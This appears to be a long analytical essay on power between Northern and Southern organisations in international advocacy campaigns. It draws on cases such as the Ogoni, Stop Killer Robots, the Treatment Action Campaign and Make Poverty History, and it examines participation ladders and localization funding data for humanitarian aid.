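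The help did not save their leader, Saro-Wiwa. *From Ethnic to Environmental Conflict*, Bob's chapter on the case, says a military tribunal tried him and other MOSOP members in 1995 for incitement to murder, on flimsy evidence. Bill Clinton, Nelson Mandela and John Major put pressure on the Nigerian government, so most of the steps in the boomerang model had taken place. The government still hanged Saro-Wiwa and eight others on 10 November. Bob nevertheless credits the movement with remarkable successes, above all winning wide support for a people few outsiders had heard of. Shell had suspended production in Ogoniland in mid-1993, which Human Rights Watch links to local and international protests.

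Foreign support can also change who has power inside a movement. Bob argues that NGOs prefer a united movement with a charismatic leader, so the most democratic movements may receive the least help. He adds that leaders who succeed abroad usually speak good English and understand Western protest and the media, so they resemble their foreign audience more than their own followers. He reports that some Tibetans are unhappy with the Dalai Lama's leadership, but his international standing leaves them effectively powerless. A coalition that looks for one articulate spokesperson per country could have the same effect on a smaller scale, because journalists will keep calling that person even if other groups in the country disagree.

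### Why campaigners ignored autonomous weapons, then adopted them

Bob mostly studied movements looking for sponsors, while Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied the organisations that turn causes down. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she asked why campaigners had secured bans on some weapons while at least as many comparable weapons escaped their attention. She concluded that the decisions of highly connected organisations, which she calls "agenda-vetting", are an important part of the answer, and that looking only at states or at the people who first promote a new issue misses this.

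Her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) extends the argument. In a preview on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she describes a study, funded by the US National Science Foundation, of how issues gained and lost prominence among organisations concerned with human security, meaning the safety of people rather than states. The wider project included focus groups with people who worked in this field. She also followed three campaigns from 2007 onwards. One called on armies to make amends to civilians harmed in lawful attacks, one sought to ban the circumcision of infant boys, and one sought to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Because she followed these campaigns before anyone knew whether they would succeed, her study is less likely to overlook failures than one that starts with famous campaigns and works backwards.

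Academics had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004. When Carpenter asked leading disarmament campaigners about the issue in 2009, many were bemused. They said that people in war zones faced more serious threats and that nobody had yet built or used such weapons. One told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." By the spring of 2011, no NGO had formally put the subject on its agenda.

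Late that year, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, acknowledged the ethical problems in a speech on new technologies. In 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots. The campaign launched in London in April 2013 and had 29 member organisations by mid-May.

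Autonomous weapons still did not exist when the campaign began, so their absence can't fully explain why NGOs had refused earlier. The severity of the harm doesn't explain the NGOs' choices either. Carpenter points to depleted uranium munitions, which critics accuse of harming the health of thousands of people in conflict zones. Activists had opposed these munitions for longer without winning comparable attention. Nor does public concern explain why NGOs chose autonomous weapons. Carpenter notes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that the public was barely aware of them, while remotely piloted drones were already a prominent issue.

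Carpenter argues that an organisation's power to vet an agenda comes from its ties to others in a network rather than from its own qualities. Human Rights Watch could start a campaign because many organisations watched what it did and it had access to governments. Gatekeepers also consider how an issue will affect their relationships. They may ask whether the issue belongs to another organisation, which other issues people will associate it with and whether their usual partners will follow. Two equally harmful weapons can therefore have very different chances of becoming the subject of a campaign.

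Other causes may have contributed. A reader of the blog suggested that drones had brought the subject to public attention, and that the end of the campaign against cluster munitions had given campaigners time for a new issue. Governments adopted the treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008, so the timing is at least plausible. Carpenter replied that many of these factors mattered and that she did not claim networks outweighed everything else. In her view, the other factors often worked through connections between issues. For instance, autonomous weapons are different from drones, but people saw the two as related, which helped to explain where in the network the new issue took hold. With only a few detailed cases, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the network and how much from events.

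The people the gatekeepers ignored were not mainly Southern. Some of the most prominent, such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey in Sheffield, spoke English and worked at universities in rich countries, yet they did not get a hearing for seven years. This suggests that gatekeeping is partly a problem of connections and would not disappear if the gatekeepers hired more staff from Africa or Asia. It probably still affects Southern groups more, because they have fewer chances to meet the people who run these organisations.

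Gatekeepers have to choose, since an organisation that accepted every cause would do none of them well. But they choose a campaign's demand as well as its subject, which makes it difficult for organisations that join later to change either. An NGO that joined the campaign on autonomous weapons in May 2013 joined one that was already calling for a ban. If it would have preferred to start with the sale of existing armed drones to governments in its region, it had to persuade organisations that had already publicly committed to a ban. Campaigns on AI risk, like this one, ask governments to limit technology before its worst effects have occurred. They therefore have few victims who could start a boomerang, and a few well-connected organisations can more easily define the problem.

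### A campaign that began in Cape Town

The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a Southern organisation, set a demand that large Northern organisations then supported, which shows that Northern funders and gatekeepers do not decide everything. Zackie Achmat, an anti-apartheid veteran who was living with HIV, founded TAC with a small group of other activists in Cape Town in December 1998 to demand medicines for people with the virus. Antiretroviral drugs were already keeping people with HIV alive in rich countries, but a year's treatment could cost more than $10,000, and many aid donors thought Africa should concentrate on prevention.

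Some 40 pharmaceutical companies had gone to court earlier that year to stop a South African law that would make cheaper medicines available. TAC joined the case in 2001 to support the law and described patients' situation to the judges. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), Oxfam and activists in several countries campaigned alongside it, and the companies withdrew that April. TAC also sued its own government for restricting nevirapine to a few pilot sites. The drug lowers the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restriction.

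American AIDS and consumer groups were already challenging drug companies over patents and prices independently of TAC, and MSF had its own reasons for wanting affordable medicines. TAC controlled the South African part of the struggle, including the demands, the timing and the decision to take on a government that many foreign supporters of the anti-apartheid movement admired.

Several things made this possible. TAC had thousands of members, many of them poor and living with HIV, and it taught them enough about the science to argue with officials. A funder could not have found another organisation like it. South Africa also had independent courts and a new constitution that guaranteed access to health care, so TAC could win at home without waiting for foreign governments to act. TAC depended heavily on foreign grants, which is evidence that Northern money need not bring a Northern agenda.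 However, it refused money from pharmaceutical companies, and its funders supported aims its members had already chosen.

Bob could fairly reply that TAC also had what his theory says a movement needs. Achmat was an eloquent English speaker, the drug companies were villains whom people in Europe and America recognised, and AIDS already had an organised following there. A Southern campaign on an issue that Northern organisations had ignored would be a harder test of his theory. TAC's methods would also have been of limited use to the Ogoni, who faced a military government and a tribunal picked by that government. The Ogoni needed foreign allies far more than TAC did, so they had less freedom to choose what to tell those allies.

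## Tokenism: the difference between endorsing, being consulted and deciding

TAC's members chose their campaign's demands. Many other Southern organisations appear in international campaigns only as names on a list, which does not show whether they helped write the demands or first saw them the day before the launch. Critics call this kind of listing tokenism, meaning that it includes people visibly without giving them influence over the outcome. To use the word fairly, we need to know how much influence is enough.

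### Arnstein's ladder

The standard scale comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the final plan. She had been chief adviser on the subject in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Her rungs, from the bottom, are:

1. Manipulation: officials put residents on committees to win their support or to display it.
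2. Therapy: officials treat the residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them.
3. Informing: officials tell residents what will happen and offer no way to reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions and promise nothing.
5. Placation: residents give advice and may hold a few seats, but officials keep the right to decide.
6. Partnership: residents can negotiate and make trade-offs with officials.
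7. Delegated power: residents have the dominant say over a particular plan or programme.
8. Citizen control: residents govern the programme or institution themselves.

Arnstein called manipulation and therapy non-participation. She classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism, because citizens at these levels can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. They have real power only from partnership upwards. According to i2Insights' *Stakeholder engagement* (2022), she thought even partnership works only if the representatives are accountable to an organised base in their community.

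In one of her examples of manipulation, officials ask a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a centre that will house health, welfare and employment workers. They do not mention that the $2 million-a-year centre will only refer people to the same queues at the same agencies across town. The residents sign, and proudly tell their neighbours that they have taken part. By this standard, an NGO that signs a campaign text on the basis of a misleading summary has not reached tokenism, while one that has read the full text in good time has reached at least the rung of informing.

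Consultation can achieve more than its place on the ladder suggests. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. In New Haven, officials held a public meeting on a plan they had already written and asked for a show of hands on whether people favoured a health clinic. Residents had no power to insist in either city, and the outcomes differed because only the Denver planners were willing to learn from them.

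Arnstein knew her ladder was crude. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that in real life there might be 150 rungs. She also left out the obstacles to climbing, which include racism and paternalism among the powerful, and weak organisation and distrust among the powerless. A coalition partner can also be on several rungs at once, for instance if it negotiates the text but learns about the budget from a newsletter. Scoring each decision separately, as Greijn and Elbers recommend, avoids this problem.

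### What each side wants from taking part

Arnstein ranked how much power people have, whereas White (1996), in *Depoliticising development*, distinguished four forms of participation in development projects by what each side hopes to gain.

| Form | What the organisers want | What the participants want | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Legitimacy | To be included | Zambian women stay on the books of groups that government departments set up, but rarely attend |
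| Instrumental | Efficiency | The result, with their own effort as a cost | Villagers supply free labour to build a school |
| Representative | A project that lasts | Leverage over the project | Bangladeshi fishing families form a co-operative and negotiate its shape with an NGO |
| Transformative | Empowerment | Empowerment | Philippine hillside families run a shop together and begin to act politically |

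The Zambian departments can show that they have a popular base, and the women can check from time to time whether any loans are on offer. Both sides get something, so it is not obvious that anyone has been wronged. Similarly, an NGO in a small country might sign an international appeal because being associated with it helps the NGO get a meeting with a minister.

White begins with Bangladeshi NGO leaders whom official agencies have invited to discuss a plan. If the leaders stay away, they lose their grounds for complaining that nobody considered the poor. If they go, the agencies may ignore them and still list them among the experts whose opinions the plan reflects. The leaders want leverage, while the agencies want to be able to cite them. White thinks this mismatch is probably usual.

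She also warns against taking modest wishes at face value. The Zambian women could have used their groups to demand better services from the government, but they had little reason to expect any change. Participants can also use a project for their own purposes. When a Bangladeshi NGO installed hand pumps in fields to irrigate vegetables, villagers moved the pumps to their homes because they cared more about household water.

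The main objection to ladders is that they treat more control as always better. Tritter and McCallum (2006) made this case in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, using evidence on health services in five countries. They argued that Arnstein concentrates on power and ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring, and that for some people taking part is itself the goal. White adds that people have other uses for their time, and that some attend meetings only because they do not trust anyone to represent them.

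For two decades, the American researchers Bailey and Grossardt have shown Arnstein's ladder to people at public meetings and professional planning forums and asked which rung they would prefer. *The Arnstein Gap* (2025) reports more than 8,000 responses from 24 countries, with over 96 per cent for partnership and almost none for citizen control. When asked which rung they were actually on, most groups gave answers that averaged around three, which is informing.

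The answers were so nearly unanimous that some respondents may have picked the rung labelled "partnership" because the word is attractive. In a separate study of a Kansas City streetcar project, which the two researchers cite, a lower share chose partnership (74 of 87 respondents). People who come to planning meetings are also unusually interested in planning. Still, the results support only part of the objection to ladders. Most respondents did not want to run everything, but they wanted to share in the decision rather than only be consulted. A Southern NGO with four employees may likewise not want to manage a coalition's payroll but still want to be able to block a sentence that would embarrass it at home.

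### Responsibility to partners in a campaign

Arnstein and White both describe an authority dealing with the people its plans affect. In an international campaign, however, several organisations act at once in different places, and none of them governs the rest. Jordan and van Tuijl (1998), in *Political Responsibility in NGO Advocacy Exploring Emerging Shapes of Global Democracy*, proposed the term "political responsibility" for this situation. They mean the obligations an NGO takes on when it presents other people's interests in a place those people cannot easily reach, such as the World Bank's offices in Washington. They argue that NGOs are representing interests even when, as many do, they say they represent nobody and only pass on information.

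These obligations cover who acts where, who sets the agenda and strategy, how partners share money and information, and how formal their relations are. They also include translation, since a partner cannot object to a document it cannot read. Jordan and van Tuijl then sort campaigns into four types:

- In a cooperative campaign, which they also call "hybrid", the partners' aims interlock, they review strategy together, and they take only the risks that the most vulnerable can bear.
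- In a concurrent campaign, the aims differ but are compatible, and the partners consult each other often.
- In a disjointed or "disassociated" campaign, the aims conflict, and more information flows from South to North than back.
- In a competitive campaign, the aims are opposed, the partners have no direct contact, and nobody is accountable to the people affected.

Their disjointed case began in 1988, when the American company Scott Paper announced a $654 million pulp project in Irian Jaya, the Indonesian part of New Guinea, with a planned eucalyptus plantation of up to 200,000 hectares. Local NGOs obtained the plans, translated them into Indonesian and discussed them in village meetings. By 1989 they had broadly accepted the plantation and were bargaining over jobs, environmental controls and compensation for tribal land. Scott had started to map the area from village maps, which showed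 traditional ownership better than the official ones, and was willing to discuss leasing the land.

Meanwhile, the Rainforest Action Network, Survival International and other foreign groups threatened a consumer boycott unless Scott left the rainforest and tribal land untouched. They worked mainly with a coalition of NGOs in Jakarta and had little contact with those in Irian Jaya. Scott withdrew in October 1989. A local NGO then wrote to Survival International, agreeing that ending the project altogether would be best. But the authorities were already negotiating with other foreign investors, and the local NGO asked what the international NGOs would do if the next company came from Japan, Taiwan or Korea and was less willing to talk.

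The foreign groups had reason to doubt that the villagers had freely accepted the plantation. They suspected that years of repression had worn people down and that villagers lacked the full facts, and the government had nearly closed the area to outsiders. But that was a reason to work harder at reaching the villagers, and the foreign groups instead made the decision without them.

By contrast, Jordan and van Tuijl rate the campaign against the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river as cooperative. When people in the valley decided not to take part in an academic study of their movement, every international group respected the decision. People in the valley could also enforce their wishes by cutting off information to activists who went too far. Jordan and van Tuijl consider this campaign exceptional and think most networks should aim for the concurrent type. They wrote partly from their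 own experience of such networks and offered the cases as illustrations, so their labels are best read as informed judgements.

### A working test of a decision role

The labels describe whole campaigns, but a partner deciding whether to join one needs a narrower test. A partner has a decision role if a rule or record shows that its objection could have changed or stopped the text, the budget, the strategy or the choice of spokesperson.

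The words "could have" matter because a partner that agreed with everything may still have had the power to object. A rule or a record is needed because organisers will nearly always say they would have listened. A rule is better evidence that the partner has a right, while a record better shows that the right works in practice. Without a rule, a record may show only that one coordinator was generous.

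A coalition of 200 organisations with a secretariat in Brussels might want governments to ban a pesticide at once, while its Southern partners would prefer a three-year transition so that small farmers can find a substitute.

A farmers' association in Malawi has been asked to be a signatory. It received the final text with two weeks to reply, and if it refuses, the coalition will launch with 199 names instead of 200. The association controls only the use of its own name, so it has no decision-making role. It would have leverage if the launch could not go ahead without it, but it should then ask for any change before signing, because it would lose most of that leverage afterwards.

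A Kenyan toxicologist sits on the advisory board. The secretariat must ask for her opinion but may ignore it. If the minutes show that she argued for a transition and the secretariat added one, she had influence, and it would be unfair to call her a token. But she had no decision role, because the director was free to refuse. Evidence of a decision role would be minutes showing that the secretariat gave way when it did not want to, or a rule that stops it from publishing over the board's objection.

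The co-drafter, a lawyer at an Indian NGO, writes half of the text and includes the transition herself. She has a decision role over the text only if it needs her approval, and even then she has none over the budget or the choice of spokesperson. If a committee can strike out her paragraph without asking her, she has supplied only labour, much like White's villagers who built the school.

Finally, a Ghanaian trade union has one of nine votes on the steering committee, which approves the text, the money and the spokespeople. The union passes the test if its vote could change a decision. Arnstein's warning about placation applies here, because a majority can outvote a few representatives. If the other eight always vote together, the union has little influence, whatever its rights under the constitution. Its power to block a decision also depends on the voting rules.

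The test does not detect partners who stay silent because they expect to lose. White treats the absence of conflict in supposedly participatory programmes as grounds for suspicion. If a coalition has never had to change anything for a Southern partner, there is no evidence yet that it would.

### Is a signature enough?

The Malawian association has what we can call endorsement-only participation, a role limited to signing or supporting a text that others wrote and control. The argument against it runs as follows:

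1. A coalition gains legitimacy from the names of its Southern signatories.
2. Those names conceal disagreement, because a signature looks the same whether the signatory likes the whole text or only most of it.
3. Signatories may pay a price at home for a position they did not shape.
4. An organisation that lends its legitimacy and bears a risk should have some say over what it is supporting.

Therefore a coalition wrongs its Southern partners if it offers them nothing beyond endorsement.

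*NGOs' transnational advocacy networks* (2001) treats legitimacy as a quality that other people ascribe to an NGO, and a minister may well see an NGO as more legitimate when its appeal carries 60 African names. Every petition gains legitimacy from its signatories in this way. But the appeal becomes misleading when the organisers describe the text as what African civil society demands, although the 60 organisations merely agreed to it.

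All petitions also conceal some disagreement, and most readers know that signatories rarely agree with every line. The concealment is more serious if the disagreement follows a pattern. If most Southern signatories wanted the transition and most Northern ones did not, the joint text hides a split that a government in Malawi would want to know about. Publishing the signatories' reservations next to the text would remove much of this problem with little extra work.

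A campaign victory can be riskier for Southern NGOs than for their Northern partners. In August 1995 the World Bank dropped its support for the Arun III dam in Nepal, which Nepali and foreign NGOs had opposed. According to Jordan and van Tuijl, the Nepali NGOs at first hid their satisfaction because they feared a backlash from local groups that had expected to benefit from the dam, while the foreign NGOs put out a statement presuming that Nepalis were dancing in the street. The Nepali NGOs had helped to direct the campaign, so having a say did not protect them from this risk. It does let a partner judge the risk for itself.

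It seems right to me that people who bear a risk should have a say, but that does not settle how large a say they should have. In a low-risk case, it might be enough to see the text in advance, have enough time to consult members and have a right to withdraw.

Defenders of the ordinary sign-on letter have three good replies. Signing is voluntary, and an organisation that dislikes the text can decline to sign. Two hundred organisations cannot write a page together, so any joint text needs a few drafters. And most Northern signatories do not decide anything either, so it is odd to describe their Southern counterparts as victims of Northern power.

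The point about consent is weaker where signatories depend on the organisers for money, and White notes that people may participate for "unfree reasons". Governments may also listen to only one coalition, so an NGO has to either endorse another organisation's words or go unheard. But White thinks refusing can sometimes be the most empowering choice.

The need for few drafters is a reason to keep the group small, but not to choose everyone from one part of the world. Six drafters from six regions can write a page about as quickly as six from Brussels. They may argue for longer, but some of those arguments would otherwise happen after publication.

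The comparison with Northern signatories is the hardest to answer. A small charity in Leeds has no more control over the pesticide text than the association in Malawi has. The difference, if there is one, is that the people writing the text probably include some who know the charity's circumstances, but may include nobody who has ever depended on the pesticide, as the Malawian farmers have. This reply assumes that organisations from the same region tend to share interests, and Arnstein's caution about blocs is a reason not to press it too far. I think the argument works against coalitions that claim to speak for the South or whose demands fall mainly on Southern countries, but not against an honest petition that claims only to list its supporters.

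### Make Poverty History

The British campaign Make Poverty History is a difficult case for both sides. It grew out of meetings that Oxfam began in late 2003. By mid-2005 it had over 460 member organisations, including charities, churches and trade unions. The campaign's own account lists the G8 summit of rich countries in Scotland among its targets for the year (Make Poverty History, 2005). The campaign demanded fairer trade, more and better aid, and the cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts. About 200,000 people marched in Edinburgh on 2 July to support these demands.

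*Inside the Murky World of Make Poverty History* (Hodkinson, 2005) is the fullest contemporary account of the Make Poverty History campaign's internal disputes. Hodkinson wrote for *Red Pepper*, a left-wing magazine that opposed the campaign's closeness to the government, and relied partly on anonymous insiders. One critic he names is Kofi Maluwi Klu, a Ghanaian activist who had coordinated the Jubilee 2000 Africa Campaign on debt. Klu called Make Poverty History a massive step backwards even from that earlier campaign. He said that Northern NGOs overwhelmingly led it and that its message was that white millionaire pop stars would save helpless Africans. He cited the African liberation movement's saying "nothing about us, without us".

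Brian Ashley of Jubilee South, which campaigned against Southern countries' debt, disputed the text. He argued that by asking for the cancellation of "unpayable" debts, the campaign accepted that the debts were legitimate. Many dated from colonial rule or from the steep rise in interest rates in the 1970s and 1980s, and countries had already repaid them many times over. He wanted all Southern countries' debts cancelled unconditionally. A British supporter wearing the campaign's white wristband would have had little chance of learning that Southern debt campaigners rejected its debt demand as too weak.

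But the campaign's leaders overruled many Northern organisations too. Its coordinating team, which included Oxfam, the Trades Union Congress and the charity Comic Relief, twice vetoed an application by Britain's Stop the War Coalition to join. Hodkinson reports that Oxfam's annual income was over £180 million, while War on Want, a more radical member, had just over £1 million. The film director Richard Curtis, a co-founder of Comic Relief, brought in a £1 million donation and more than £4 million of free advertising time. Critics said he used his position to keep the campaign from attacking Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. One insider complained that the public message often had nothing to do with what members had democratically agreed. War on Want's campaigns director, John Hilary, told openDemocracy, a political website, that the government was hijacking the campaign.

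So the defence is right that most Northern members did not control the campaign, but they did have some documented power. They met in a monthly assembly, blocked a billboard that would have shown Brown beside Gandhi and Nelson Mandela, and, after complaints in the press, got the coalition to bring forward a report criticising the government. By the test above, they could change at least some of the publicity and strategy. Hodkinson records no comparable case of an African organisation stopping anything.

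Africans did take part, and they did not all agree with Klu. *Interview with Yassine Fall* (Smith, 2005), conducted at the summit on 6 July, introduces Fall as the campaign's "Southern Representative", but that title does not establish whether she could have changed a demand. Fall wanted to make the G8 accountable, while Nicola Bullard of Focus on the Global South, a research group in Bangkok, considered it illegitimate and opposed lobbying it at all. Ezra Mbogori, who ran an NGO in Zimbabwe, wanted to build on the public's enthusiasm, according to SOFII's *Three little words lost*. A Southern veto would therefore have raised the question of which Southerners should hold it.

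The choice of spokespeople is easier to judge. *Oh No, They Didn't! Bono and Geldoff* (Hodkinson, 2005) reported that after the summit the media led with the rock star Bob Geldof's verdict. Kumi Naidoo, the South African chair of the global coalition to which the British campaign belonged, had just given his own. An essay on openDemocracy complained that power had moved north, to campaigners "speaking for Africa", and asked whether readers could name one African who had been heard all year. Journalists were partly responsible, since nobody could force them to quote Naidoo. But the campaign had built its publicity around celebrities, so it should have expected reporters to prefer them.

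The campaign's best defence is that it was a national coalition lobbying its own government. British voters had the standing to make demands of Blair, and British organisations knew how to reach those voters. That would justify British control over the march, the advertising and the lobbying in London. The defence is less convincing for the debt demand, which concerned what African and other Southern countries owed and why. Harrison (2010), in *The Africanization of poverty*, observes that the campaign's claims about justice did not originally refer to any particular place. As the campaign's public message came to focus on Africa, the case for giving Africans a say became stronger.

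Giving Jubilee South a role in decisions would have had drawbacks for the campaign. A demand to cancel every Southern country's debt would probably have lost it the government's goodwill, and perhaps some of its members. Monbiot wrote in *Africa's New Best Friends* that the aims of the Edinburgh march were so loose that anyone could join, which he called both its strength and its weakness. Campaigners who valued the government's support could reasonably have refused Ashley's wording, but they would have had to refuse it openly and explain to him why a smaller demand was better for the countries that owed the money.

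## Localization: the attempt to move money to local organisations

In 2005, Make Poverty History asked rich countries for more aid. In 2016, a group of donors and aid agencies promised to change who receives aid during wars and disasters. Aid workers call this reform localization, and it aims to move humanitarian funding and leadership to organisations in the affected countries.

*Financing locally-led action* (Poole and Swithern, 2025) distinguishes funders who treat localization as decentralisation from those who want devolved, locally led action. A funder might decentralise by paying a Sudanese organisation to hand out food under the funder's plan, while devolution would mean letting that organisation decide whether food was what people needed.

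### The promise of a quarter

The best-known promise is part of the Grand Bargain, a voluntary agreement that donor governments, UN agencies, international NGOs and local groups made in 2016. According to Devex's *Why the 'Grand Bargain' failed to deliver its promise of local funding*, the signatories pledged to give at least 25 per cent of their humanitarian funding to local and national organisations by 2020, "as directly as possible". Strack and Taisson recall in *Interview with Sarah Strack* that the signatories also promised to reduce paperwork for local organisations and invest in their capacity.

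Whether a signatory has kept this pledge depends on who counts as local. *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026) sets out the definition in use, which came from consultations in 2017. An NGO counts if it is headquartered in the aid-receiving country where it works and is not affiliated with an international NGO. The Kenyan branch of a global charity therefore doesn't normally count, unless it raises its own money and governs itself. National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies count in their own countries.

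Money given to governments also counts as local funding, so a grant to a ministry in Yemen counts the same as one to a women's group in a Yemeni village. There are reasons to include governments, since they run hospitals and disaster agencies and will remain after foreign organisations leave, but some are also parties to the wars that people are fleeing.

The research organisation Development Initiatives explains that "as directly as possible" allows one intermediary. If Germany gives money to UNICEF and UNICEF passes it to a Somali NGO, it counts towards the 25 per cent, but not if UNICEF gives it to an international NGO that then pays the Somali one.

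The signatories took even longer to agree on how to measure progress towards the target than to define it. They settled on a common method only in 2023, three years after their deadline. Estimates of the share of funding that went directly to local organisations in 2022 vary. Devex reports two independent estimates, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, while Pearson and Rieger later put the figure at 2.3 per cent. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, concedes in *Funding for Local and National Actors* that meeting the target has "proven difficult" and names the need for consistent definitions as one challenge.

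### What reached local organisations

Earlier estimates relied mainly on OCHA's Financial Tracking Service, a database that covers what governments give fairly well but has little on what recipients such as UN agencies pass on. Pearson and Rieger, who work with the London think tank ODI Global, added the lists of partners that four large UN agencies have published for the years since 2022, along with records from the Red Cross and the UN's pooled funds. This raised the share of humanitarian money they could trace in 2024 from about a fifth to 61 per cent.

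In 2024, 9.5 per cent of international humanitarian funding, about $3.6 billion, reached local and national organisations, directly or through an intermediary. Only 3.8 per cent went to them directly. The combined share was down from 10.8 per cent in 2023. Total humanitarian funding fell by 6 per cent between the two years, while the amount reaching local organisations fell by 17 per cent.

The Dutch foreign ministry paid for the study through a programme with Oxfam that promotes local leadership, so its sponsors had an interest in the subject. But the authors published their method and left out claims that nobody could check, including some that would have made Oxfam look better.

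The untraced 39 per cent could include more local funding, but it seems unlikely that the true share in 2024 reached 25 per cent. That would require about 40 per cent of the untraced money to have gone to local organisations, compared with about 16 per cent of the money that Pearson and Rieger could trace.

No country with a UN-coordinated response plan reached 25 per cent over 2022–2024. Among the largest recipients, Yemen came closest with a fifth, followed by Pakistan with 19 per cent. The share was 3.8 per cent in South Sudan and 2.2 per cent in Cameroon. Among UN agencies, UNICEF passed on 17 per cent of its humanitarian money to local organisations and the World Food Programme (WFP) 1.5 per cent, though WFP's public data leaves out most of what it channels through governments.

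### How the definition changes the answer

Yemen's high share comes mostly from Saudi Arabia, which reported over $1 billion in support to Yemeni ministries in those three years. In 2024, Saudi grants to governments came to $705 million. This money counts as local funding, but it doesn't help Yemeni NGOs run their own programmes.

Pearson and Rieger's figures imply a worldwide total of about $38 billion for 2024. Each row of the table uses that total but a different definition of money reaching local organisations. The percentages below the first row are approximate.

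| What counts as local funding in 2024 | Amount | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson and Rieger's count | $3.6 billion | 9.5% |
| The same, without Saudi grants to governments | $2.9 billion | 7.6% |
| The same, without any grants to governments | $2.3 billion | 6% |
| Local and national NGOs only | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| Pearson and Rieger's count plus international NGOs' own reports | $4.3 billion | 11.4% |
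| The same, with WFP's own figure as well | $5.9 billion | 15.5% |

Eleven international NGOs told the Grand Bargain that they had given local organisations $717 million in 2024. Pearson and Rieger looked for this money in two public databases and found $14 million in the Financial Tracking Service, all of it reported by the recipients, and $24 million in the International Aid Transparency Initiative. They estimate that including unverified reports from international NGOs would raise the overall share to 12.1 per cent, slightly more than simply adding the $717 million would give.

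The NGOs may have made the grants even though the records are missing. Entering thousands of small payments in a database takes staff time, and Christian Aid, for instance, publishes its payments without marking which are humanitarian. But without the records, nobody outside an NGO can check whether it has counted its own affiliates as local or included money that had already passed through a UN agency.

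WFP reported $1.8 billion, almost seven times the $261 million that Pearson and Rieger could find. Part of the gap probably consists of the value of food and cash that local partners handed out on WFP's behalf. A warehouse in Chad that distributes $5 million worth of WFP's grain has not received a $5 million grant. The 2023 monitoring agreement excludes such assistance, but WFP is among the few signatories that have not endorsed it.

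Development aid has the same problem. *What's inside USAID's latest localization report?* (Miolene, 2025) reports that USAID directed 11.2 per cent of its eligible funding to local organisations in 2024, by its own count. An analysis on ReliefWeb, OCHA's information service, put USAID at 5.1 per cent for the same fiscal year, counting only project funding that went straight to local organisations and excluding governments. Both figures can be right because the two counts include different money.

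Even the highest figure in the table is well below 25 per cent, so the signatories as a group have not met the target under any of these definitions. The choice of definition still matters a great deal when comparing two donors or two years.

### International NGOs that claim to have reached a quarter

Since 2015, 44 international NGOs have made a stricter promise by signing Charter for Change, whose commitments include passing at least 25 per cent of their humanitarian funding to national NGOs. Grants to governments do not count towards the 25 per cent. According to Charter for Change's *Spotlight 2025* (2026), the signatories that reported passed on a weighted average of 27 per cent in 2024.

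The organisations reported these figures themselves, and only 32 of the 44 did so. An NGO that had passed on very little money had less reason to answer the survey. Charter for Change's *2024 Spotlight* (2026), based on 23 of 39 signatories, found an average slightly below the target, so some of the later rise may come from the change in who replied. About half of those reporting in the latest survey publish what they give local partners.

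Still, the results suggest that an international NGO can pass on a quarter of its money if it wants to. In reports to the Grand Bargain, Christian Aid put the share it passed on at 78 per cent of income, Oxfam and CARE at 26 per cent, and the Norwegian Refugee Council at 6 per cent. These organisations do different work, and one that employs its own relief teams will pass on less.

### Short grants and fixed purposes

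A local organisation can do more with $200,000 over two years than with the same amount over seven months, because in seven months it would hardly have hired staff before having to let them go. Pearson and Rieger have data on grant length only for refugee-led organisations. The median grant lasted 24 months when it came directly from a government or foundation, 12 months through an intermediary other than an international NGO, and 7 months through an international NGO.

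They conclude that grants get shorter as they pass through intermediaries. That is plausible, because an NGO with a one-year grant cannot safely promise its partner a two-year grant. But 49 of the 50 direct grants came from foundations, so the comparison may mainly show that foundations give longer grants than governments do. The comparison would be more convincing if it followed the same donor's money along both routes.

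Donors also earmark money, or tie it to a particular country, theme or project. In 2024 they earmarked 85 per cent of the recorded funding for local organisations and governments, compared with 62 per cent for international organisations. The two groups have different donors, so the gap does not necessarily show distrust of local organisations. Much of the 2024 jump in earmarking for the local group came from Saudi grants to the Yemeni government, which grew from $338 million to $654 million while the earmarked share rose from 14 to 96 per cent.

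The labels are also unreliable. The Financial Tracking Service applies the label "unearmarked" to an EU grant for school repairs in Ukraine and a $300 million Saudi gift of fuel for Ukrainian power stations.

Overheads are the costs that no single project covers, such as rent, audits and an accountant's salary. An NGO that receives only project money can carry out the project but can't build the financial systems that donors want to see before they trust it with more. Pearson and Rieger report that 40 organisations had policies or guidance on paying local partners' overheads by 2026, up from 8 in 2022. OCHA's pooled funds allow up to 7 per cent for overheads, but organisations that received the money through another organisation got only 5.2 per cent on average. In the Charter for Change survey, 44 per cent of signatories had no policy of supporting overheads.

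### Pooled funds

A country-based pooled fund combines money from several donors for use in one country. OCHA manages the fund, and a UN coordinator and an advisory board in the country decide which organisations receive grants. A donor can support dozens of Sudanese or Congolese groups by signing one agreement with OCHA. Because OCHA is the only intermediary, the grants count towards the 25 per cent target.

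Local organisations received 46 per cent of the money from these funds in 2025, up from 18 per cent in 2016. Including money that other recipients passed on to them, their share was 55 per cent, or $506 million. This is unusually high for humanitarian aid, though the share rose in recent years partly because the funds shrank. In 2022 local organisations received $438 million, which was 36 per cent of a larger total.

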